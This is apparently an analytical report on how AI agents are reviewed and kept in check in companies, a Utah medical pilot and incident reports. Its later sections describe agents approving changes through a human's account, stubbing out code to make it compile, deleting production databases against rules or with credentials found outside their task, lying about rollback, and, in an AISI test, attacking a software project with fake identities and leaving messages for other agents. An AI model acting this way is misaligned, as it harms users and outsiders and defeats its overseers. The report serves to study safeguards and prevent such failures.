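The large gap for reorganised code makes sense, because tests may not cover every behaviour meant to stay the same. But the survey always asked about human changes first and worded the AI question slightly differently, so Rahman, Alam and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds.

Reviewers appear less demanding in repository records, where most of the merged pull requests from agents that Peralta and colleagues read showed no revision after feedback. Some of those requests may already have had everything the reviewer wanted. The survey also recruited partly from developers who had posted review comments in popular projects, a group that excludes people who merge without comment.

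A recorded approval may not come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. For 71 of the 263 merges made under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

### Work that tests cannot check

Most of these studies were of software developers, but the systems in the 2025 survey covered 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services. Coding agents were unusual in getting quick feedback from tests. A mistake by the insurance agent may go unnoticed until somebody loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

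Experts therefore have to do more of the checking. The insurance team has a second model score its confidence in each answer. Experts examine the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can catch wrong answers that received high scores, which nobody would otherwise examine.

Healthcare interviews in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describe similarly restricted agents that leave interpretation and judgement to people. One participant saw risks even in paperwork, warning that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records without human oversight, it would eventually make mistakes that severely affected people's lives.

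Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found a comparable divide within software companies. Agents mostly did work close to the code, where tests and error logs can expose some mistakes. Decisions about what a product should do or how its parts should fit together depend on knowledge scattered across departments, and software can check much less of that work.

Whether an agent saves time in such work depends on how long the expert's review takes. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said their agents were about ten times as fast as people, even when a response took minutes. If a nurse needs an hour to prepare an insurance request and an agent needs six minutes, the agent still saves more than half an hour when the nurse spends 20 minutes reviewing its work. If the nurse has to read the whole patient file to check the answer, most of that saving is lost.

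## Company accounts of working deployments

Company accounts are good evidence of how a deployment can be built, because they describe how its parts fit together in more detail than surveys of many teams do. They are much weaker evidence of how well the deployment works. Companies choose what to publish and often have a product to sell or engineers to recruit, and none of those below compared its system with a similar group that worked differently.

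### A run at Stripe

Stripe's code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year. *Minions*, a pair of posts from early 2026 by Stripe engineer Alistair Gray, describes coding agents that work unattended.

A run usually starts when an engineer tags the agent in a Slack conversation about a change. The agent receives the whole conversation and any links in it. Other runs start with a button. For example, when Stripe's automated checks detect a flaky test, they create a ticket with a button to have an agent fix it, which is almost exactly the shop's task.

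Each agent works on its own "devbox", the same kind of cloud computer that Stripe's human engineers use. A devbox is ready within 10 seconds because Stripe keeps a pool of them running with the code already copied. It has restricted internet access and no access to real customer data or live services. An engineer may have half a dozen running at once, each on a separate task.

A program called a blueprint sets the order of the work. In some steps, such as "Implement task", the model decides what to do. Other steps run as ordinary code without the model, such as uploading the branch or running linters (programs that look for style errors and common mistakes). Because the blueprint runs the linters, the agent cannot skip them. A blueprint falls between the fixed workflows that most of Pan and colleagues' interviewees used and an agent that plans its whole run.

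Stripe's agents get their tools from a shared server that has nearly 500, covering Stripe's internal systems and outside services. By default an agent gets only a small subset, but engineers can add groups of tools for their own agents. Almost all the standing instructions apply only to particular folders. Stripe says that general rules for such a large codebase would fill the model's context, the text it can take in at once, before it started work.

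The checks begin on the devbox, where the linters take less than five seconds. The agent's branch then goes to the CI servers, which select the relevant tests from more than three million. Some failures have automatic fixes, and the rest go back to the agent, which gets one more try. After the second round, the branch goes to the engineer, whether or not it passes the tests.

Stripe cites cost and diminishing returns as its reasons for the two-round limit. The limit probably also helps the reviewer, because a pass after many failures is more likely to be false.

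The engineer who started the run checks the result first. If it seems good, the engineer opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it, so the final review includes someone who did not set the task. If the result falls short, the engineer can send the agent further instructions or finish the work by hand.

### Isolation in place of permission prompts

Stripe's agents have full permissions on their devboxes and never ask for approval. Stripe argues that this is safe because any mistake stays within one devbox. If an agent deletes every file there, Stripe loses that run's work and waits ten seconds for another machine. Permission prompts would also defeat the purpose of unattended work, since an engineer running several agents would have to keep answering them.

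But the argument covers only what happens inside the devbox. The agents' tools connect to other systems, and an edited ticket or posted message remains after the devbox is gone. Stripe has a separate security control to stop agents from using their tools destructively, but the posts include almost no detail about it. That detail matters because the control has to deal with the actions that final review cannot undo.

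Isolation also took unusually little extra work at Stripe, which had built the devboxes for human developers long before it had agents. A pool of prepared machines removes the setup work that Prasakis's respondents complained about, but a company whose developers work on their own laptops would have to build the pool first.

### What 1,300 merged changes a week leave out

In early 2026, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that agents had written entirely, up from about 1,000 at the time of the first post. People reviewed all of them. The arrangement can evidently run at large scale in a business where mistakes are expensive.

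The figure of 1,300 pull requests is harder to interpret as a measure of useful work. According to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly*, the agents do best on well-defined tasks such as changing configuration, updating outside libraries and making small reorganisations of code. Many of the pull requests may therefore be small edits, but Stripe did not publish a breakdown by size or difficulty.

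The posts also don't give the number of runs that engineers discarded, which could greatly change how much review time the same 1,300 merges a week require. If engineers keep 90% of runs, they need about 1,440 runs to get 1,300 merges, and they discard about 140. If they keep only 30%, they need about 4,330 runs and discard about 3,030. At ten minutes per discarded run, they would spend about 24 hours a week examining discarded runs in the first case and about 505 in the second.

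Review time is also missing. At the 20 minutes per change assumed earlier, 1,300 final reviews would take about 433 hours a week, the full-time work of 11 people. That may be reasonable if the agents' changes replace human changes that would have needed review anyway, but less so if cheap agents led engineers to make changes that nobody would otherwise have made.

The posts also don't report how often a merged change later caused a fault. Stripe is well placed to study this by assigning flaky-test tickets at random to agents or engineers, then comparing the total hours spent, including review, and the repairs needed in the following months.

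### Agents that work on live systems

Some tasks must be done on the live system, not on a disposable machine. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that instead let Claude Code's classifier approve most actions: Nuro, which develops self-driving technology; Gusto, which sells software to small businesses; and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company. Anthropic published the post and presumably picked satisfied customers, so it is most informative about where those customers still don't rely on the classifier.

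Someone at each company required human review for certain actions. At Nuro, the engineer Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his own code but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, and he checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman at Gusto verifies every tool call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Garner gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to the company's customer and data systems. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three exceptions involve effects that are hard to undo, for which Shi and DiFranzo would advise human review. However, these are individual engineers' choices, and their colleagues may be less careful.

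Of the three companies, only Gusto gives a figure for blocked actions. Its team's own analysis found that the classifier had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from false alarms. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's own test, a session of 26 calls, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

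In the post's most striking example, Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Nuro uses long runs for tasks with a measurable score, so the agent can check its progress. Here too, the post does not say whether anyone merged the requests or how long they took to review.

### Bun: a million lines and one engineer

Changes at Stripe are usually small enough for a person to read, but in May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a change to Bun that added just over a million lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of the work, including the false starts and the faults that got through.

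Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, has more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory bugs kept appearing. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so this account too comes from the company that sells the model.

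Up to 64 agents worked at once, and they finished in 11 days. Reading a million lines at 500 an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner therefore concentrated on reviewing the process that produced the code.

Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of memory should stay in use, which Sumner also read. A trial run covered three of the 1,448 files. During the main run, Sumner watched the agents' output and usually responded to mistakes by changing their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before merging, Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the old and new code, and read "a lot of the code" in both versions side by side, though the post doesn't specify what share.

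AI reviewers covered the rest, with two more copies of Claude checking each agent's work. They saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, then released it again. Withholding the reasoning serves the same purpose as in Claude Code's classifier, though copies of one model probably still miss some of the same errors.

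The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and makes more than a million comparisons. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody deleted or skipped any. As with Carlini's C compiler, the agents had known correct results to work towards.

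Isolation was the weakest part of the setup. About two minutes into the main run, agents sharing one copy of the code began using Git commands to set aside and discard each other's changes. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner prohibited those commands in the instructions and later divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents on each. Some of Bun's tests also use huge amounts of memory and disk space or start thousands of programs. Sumner writes that these needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so the operating system limited memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times.

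The agents also took a shortcut much like the weakened test at Uber. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults introduced by the rewrite, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while the Rust equivalent removes both the check and the code inside it from the released version. A necessary step was therefore missing, but only from that version. Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place. It lowered the number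 of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

Nineteen known faults in a million lines is impressive, although the new version was still a preview when Sumner counted them. It already had many users by then, because Claude Code had run on it since 17 June. Willison confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. The new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release.

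The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and that in practice nobody would have attempted it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating it: a motivated engineer who knows the code thoroughly, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will go. Even with all three, the success rate is unknown, because companies have little reason to write about failed rewrites.

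Human review resumed once the changes were small again. After the merge, the team began testing Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, with generated inputs around the clock. Claude proposes fixes for the bugs this finds, and people review each fix. There had been around 15 fixes by July.

### Loosening review in stages

Stripe and Sumner decided for themselves how much human review was enough. In a medical pilot in Utah, physicians can review less only after the company meets conditions set in advance and the state agrees.

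Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The patient answers questions and scans their face from five angles, and the system proposes a treatment within about 15 minutes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from approved treatment pathways. The system offers creams and other topical treatments but no pills, and it does not cover severe acne. The short list of treatments is a tool limit, like the shop agent's lack of an email tool.

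The table follows the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician checks every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One physician checks a 10% sample, plus every escalation or side effect | Afterwards, sample drawn monthly |

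ASCO AI in Oncology describes the reviews somewhat differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily checks in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both accounts, the main change comes after the first stage, when a physician can correct the system's later behaviour and contact a patient but can no longer stop a bad prescription from being issued.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. The agreement requirement is a fairly good test. If physicians agree with the system 96% of the time in the long run, about the rate Nolla reports from earlier cases, the system has a 79% chance of reaching 95% on 100 prescriptions. If they agree only 90% of the time, the chance is about 6%. But a slightly weaker cream and a missed skin cancer count equally as disagreements, unless the physicians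 also record how serious each one is.

The second condition is much less informative, because serious harm from acne cream should be rare. If one patient in 1,000 suffered it, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no cases among 500 patients. A clean record after 500 patients would therefore be compatible with a risk that is quite high for a mild ailment.

Sampling has a similar limit. Suppose that in the third stage the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A random 10% sample would contain one of the 10 on average, and would contain none in about one month in three. Physicians must also examine every side effect, which should catch some of the errors the sample misses, but only if patients notice a problem and report it.

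The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the system's output causes, which gives the company a reason to be careful besides these rules. The contract also includes a statement that the state is not endorsing the product.

Critics oppose any loosening of review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that in staged pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Its letter concerned an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended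 suspending that pilot immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Checking each renewal against the existing prescription would miss that problem, because a renewal can match a prescription that is itself outdated. Nolla worked with the board before its own launch.

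Utah may soon define in law what counts as review. A November draft, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would meet that definition. The standard would also be useful outside medicine, since it excludes both checking a sample of outputs afterward and approving a whole category of actions.

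Nolla's pilot began too recently to have published results, but Utah has reported on Doctronic's. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months a medical practitioner still had to authorise every request. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed, and rated them from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. This is more than Stripe has published about its failures, but Doctronic rated the risks itself, and the summary omits the number of disagreements.

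The office had no robust evidence that the system helped patients, only anecdotes about convenience and support for several languages. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases, so Utah will have to reduce human review before it can learn much about what patients gain.

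## Incident reports: what failed and which safeguard was missing

Company accounts mostly describe deployments that worked, so incident reports are useful for tracing how an agent reached something it should have left alone. But many begin as a post by an angry user, and the first version is often wrong about how much was lost, or even whether an agent was involved. Statements from the people affected and from the companies that ran the service are therefore more reliable than the headlines.

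### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, an online service for building software, deleted a live database. This happened during a 12-day experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

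The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. The data was recovered, but accounts differ on how. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, while Fortune (2025) describes a manual recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he called "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. According to NDTV, Masad also said that users could already restore a backup with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

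The false answer about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have given up on the data. It is also a reason to be careful with the agent's most quoted statement, that it had "panicked". A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, so the explanation may be plausible without describing the actual cause, and logs of the agent's commands are much better evidence.

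### PocketOS: a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Crane, had an agent working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes what happened next.

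The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token, a credential that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

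This resembles the case in Anthropic's log in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other tokens, but here the search succeeded.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees with the other account on the deletion, the stored token and the token's excessive access, but differs on other points.

| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
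|---|---|---|
| Narrower tokens | Not available, so every token had full power | Available for a single workspace or project, but the set-up page did not make the choice obvious |
| Delay before deletion | None | None for requests from programs, 48 hours for the same action on the website |
| Backups | The latest usable copy was three months old | Railway also kept copies at another site |
| Outcome | Three months of data missing | All data recovered |

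Both sides had an interest in their version of events. Crane was considering legal action, and Railway had a product to defend. The accounts in the last row differ because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

The disagreement about tokens is partly about words. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a program can act, down to a single environment, whereas Crane wanted tokens that also limit what it can do. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the PocketOS token had to manage addresses for the company's services, presumably the live ones, so it may well have needed access to production. In that case, only a limit on the type of action would have helped. Abdelwahab describes such permissions only for outside apps that a user has authorised.

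The agent also had written rules. In its written explanation, which Crane reproduces, it quotes a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, and describes deleting a database volume as "far worse than a force push". Crane concludes that such rules are only advice and that enforcement belongs in the services the agent calls, and the experiments with gates and hidden tools suggest the same. Enforcement also needs testing. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent in Cursor's planning mode, which was marketed as read-only, deleted files after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

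Recovery didn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS depended entirely on Railway for the full recovery, so the deletion was not reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request. This seems a particularly good safeguard because nobody has to work out in advance whether a deletion is a mistake. A person who reviews the agent's work the next day can still reverse the deletion. But somebody has to look in time, and a deletion requested on Friday afternoon becomes permanent on Sunday afternoon. The delay also only covers deleting the volume itself, so an agent that has the database's password could still empty every table.

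### A live database used as a test copy

The database of a developer's personal website was destroyed on 28 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the developer had given a Claude Opus 5 agent access to the live database to repair its structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), adds that the agent could explore the code, run commands and fix problems by itself while the developer reworked some pages.

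The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, using Prisma, a database management tool. The command needs a scratch database to empty and rebuild, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma emptied or removed all 22 tables, which held users, reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 saved comparisons. Two tables disappeared altogether because the instructions for rebuilding them were out of date.

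Within minutes the agent stopped to check the damage, then reported that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. Backups and copies of the content elsewhere restored much of what was lost, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

This agent was working on roughly the task it had been assigned and, unlike the PocketOS agent, did not search for access that nobody had meant to give it. It was wrong about which database was disposable, and a separate test database would have made that mistake harmless.

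A permission prompt might not have helped, because the command's name suggests a harmless comparison and the danger was in one setting, the address of the live database. Someone who recognized the address could have caught the mistake, but the developer reportedly identified as a "vibe coder", a person who lets AI write the code and seldom reads it. A database account without permission to delete tables would have stopped Prisma whether or not anyone noticed the address.

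All of this comes from one Reddit user. The loss is plausible, and nothing suggests the user invented it, but neither Anthropic nor the database's host has confirmed it in these accounts.

### Deleted home folders

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports from the same month that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes the findings of OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. Most commonly, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

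Sottiaux found that the deletions happened mostly when Codex ran with full access, without its sandbox or automatic review of its actions. A sandbox that allows changes only inside the project would have blocked the deletions, so the link between missing protection and lost files is convincing even with so few cases. The statement does not cover how many people used Codex that way without losing anything.

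*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) mentions two public complaints from July about the model. The investor Matt Shumer reported losing almost all the files on a Mac, and a Brazilian developer reported losing a production database. The first sounds like the fault Sottiaux described. The second is harder to explain that way, because a live database is usually on another computer, and the home folder matters only if it contains the database's files or the keys to reach it.

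### The television season that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story, in which unnamed sources claimed that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material, and that many hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a technical failure but said it did not know of any AI involvement. It moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

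In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had reported what the agent was doing on the server, and guessed from its supposed permissions that it managed files. The headline attributed the deletion to an agent, but the article included TV4's denial.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found a person had deleted the material by mistake and no AI was involved. TV4 is not a neutral party, and "human error" could in principle include giving an agent too much access, but TV4 explicitly ruled out AI, and the evidence that AI was involved is anonymous. The case should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

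TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was a backup that had not worked. A working backup would have saved the season regardless of who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

### Which safeguards were missing

The table compares the cases on five safeguards. "In words" means that an instruction existed but no software enforced it.

| Case | Narrow task | Limited access | Separation from production | A person's decision | Independent backup |
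|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Freeze, in words | No | No | In words | Rollback worked |
| PocketOS | Yes | No | Staging only, and the token crossed into production | No | Old copy; Railway had a recent one |
| Claude Opus 5 | Loosely defined | No | No | No | Partial |
| GPT-5.6 home folders | Not reported | No | No sandbox in most cases | No automatic review in most cases | Not reported |
| Swedish television season | No agent confirmed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Failed |

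In each of the first three cases, the agent held or found a credential that let it destroy live data, and no software made it wait for approval. PocketOS had the clearest task and a separate environment for it, yet lost its database because one file contained a key to production. Giving an agent a narrow task doesn't prevent it from doing something else when the task gets difficult.

Of the two gaps, broad access seems the better one to close first, because a credential that cannot delete the database protects it even when nobody is paying attention. An approval prompt for the PocketOS deletion would have identified the volume by an arbitrary string of letters and digits, without marking it as production, and a tired developer could easily have approved it.

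Final review would have been too late in every case, because the data disappeared while the agent was still working. Backups made the largest difference to the outcome. Replit's user and PocketOS recovered their data, while the television producers had to re-edit a whole season.

A pattern across so few cases is weak statistical evidence. If 90% of all agents working near live data had overly broad access, three randomly chosen incidents would all involve broad access about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), even if access had no effect on the risk. The argument for limiting access is instead that, in each case, a specific restriction would have blocked the request that did the damage.

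### Agents under test that acted on outside systems

In the data-loss cases, agents damaged their users' systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, agents acted against outsiders.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which the institute tested whether seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents worked in virtual machines, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (the filters that normally block dangerous requests) to measure the most that the models could do.

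In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also tried to persuade people to run harmful code, and one person, suspicious of a file, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, although some had limited effects outside the test.

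| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share for Mythos 5 is about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, even under the same conditions. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent.

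The virtual machines kept the agents apart on AISI's computers, but the agents could all reach the same public website, and one influenced the next through it. Separate sandboxes isolate parallel agents from each other only if the agents have no shared place outside the sandboxes to leave messages.

AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The sandbox worked as AISI had configured it, with an open connection. The missing safeguard was egress control. A short allowlist would have blocked access to most of the targets, although data can still leave through an approved destination, as Anthropic found with its own allowlists.

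The task itself contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction that earlier models had not seemed to need.

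Telling them might not have been enough, since the PocketOS agent had written safety rules and broke them.

In October, AISI re-examined why Mythos 5 went as far as attacking a software project, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its first report had not established when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought the people it contacted were part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do on a company's network. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

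The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and a reviewer who checked only whether each agent had solved the challenge could have missed everything else it did.

AISI now plans to monitor its evaluations as they run, require a reason for any internet access, and check that each task can be solved within the rules. It also plans to have METR independently review the incident. An ordinary company could adopt the first three measures at moderate cost. Requiring a reason for internet access would have made the largest difference in this incident.

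The maintainer's refusal is the clearest case in these reports of a person stopping an agent, but that review came from outside AISI. AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Many public projects merge changes with no visible human review, so another project's maintainers might not have noticed. The same sequence is less likely in an ordinary deployment because the classifiers would be on, but many companies probably allow open internet access, as the test did.

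The institute groups its incident with others that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed. It sees the risk shifting from people who misuse public models to capable agents that go beyond their instructions inside research organisations, where they have unusual access. That three developers or testers have reported such cases is a reason to take this view seriously. The reports may also reflect how closely these organisations monitor their agents, since an ordinary company without comparable monitoring might never discover that its agent had contacted a stranger.

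### Why incidents don't give a rate

AISI could count its runs, but for the data-loss cases, nobody knows how many similar runs ended well. Suppose agents destroy 50 live databases in a year. That is one loss in 2,000 sessions if they had the access to do so in 100,000 sessions, and one in 200,000 if they had it in 10 million. The news would look the same either way, but a company might reasonably accept only the lower risk.

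The number of losses is just as uncertain. Lemkin and Crane are company founders who posted publicly and drew replies from chief executives or the press. A firm that quietly restores a week of lost data has little reason to tell anyone, so published cases probably miss many small losses. Some published cases also did not happen as described, such as the one about the television season.

Registries of AI incidents can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the Claude Opus 5 case, but one is the original Reddit post and the other two retell the same event. One retelling dates it to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July. The AI-generated text of the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin had announced the successful rollback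 about a day earlier. Anyone who counts entries should first trace each one to a statement by someone who was there.

Early accounts also tend to exaggerate the loss. Lemkin first believed that the data were gone, and Crane described three months of missing bookings that Railway later recovered. People post when they are most alarmed, and recovery takes time, so a collection of first reports would overstate permanent losses even if every author was honest.

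A single incident can disprove a claim that a failure is impossible. After PocketOS, a company can't assume that an agent working in staging will stay there, or that it will follow a written rule when it finds a powerful credential. Larger collections of reports can also show which faults recur, such as weak user review in the study of 290 reports of damaged files. Neither kind of evidence gives the probability that a particular deployment will fail.

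A company can estimate its rate of serious losses if it counts every session, including the uneventful ones. After 3,000 comparable sessions without a serious loss, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. That would be more than enough for an agent that can only ruin a copy of the code. But if an agent can delete the customer database and runs 50 sessions a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a loss roughly every three weeks.
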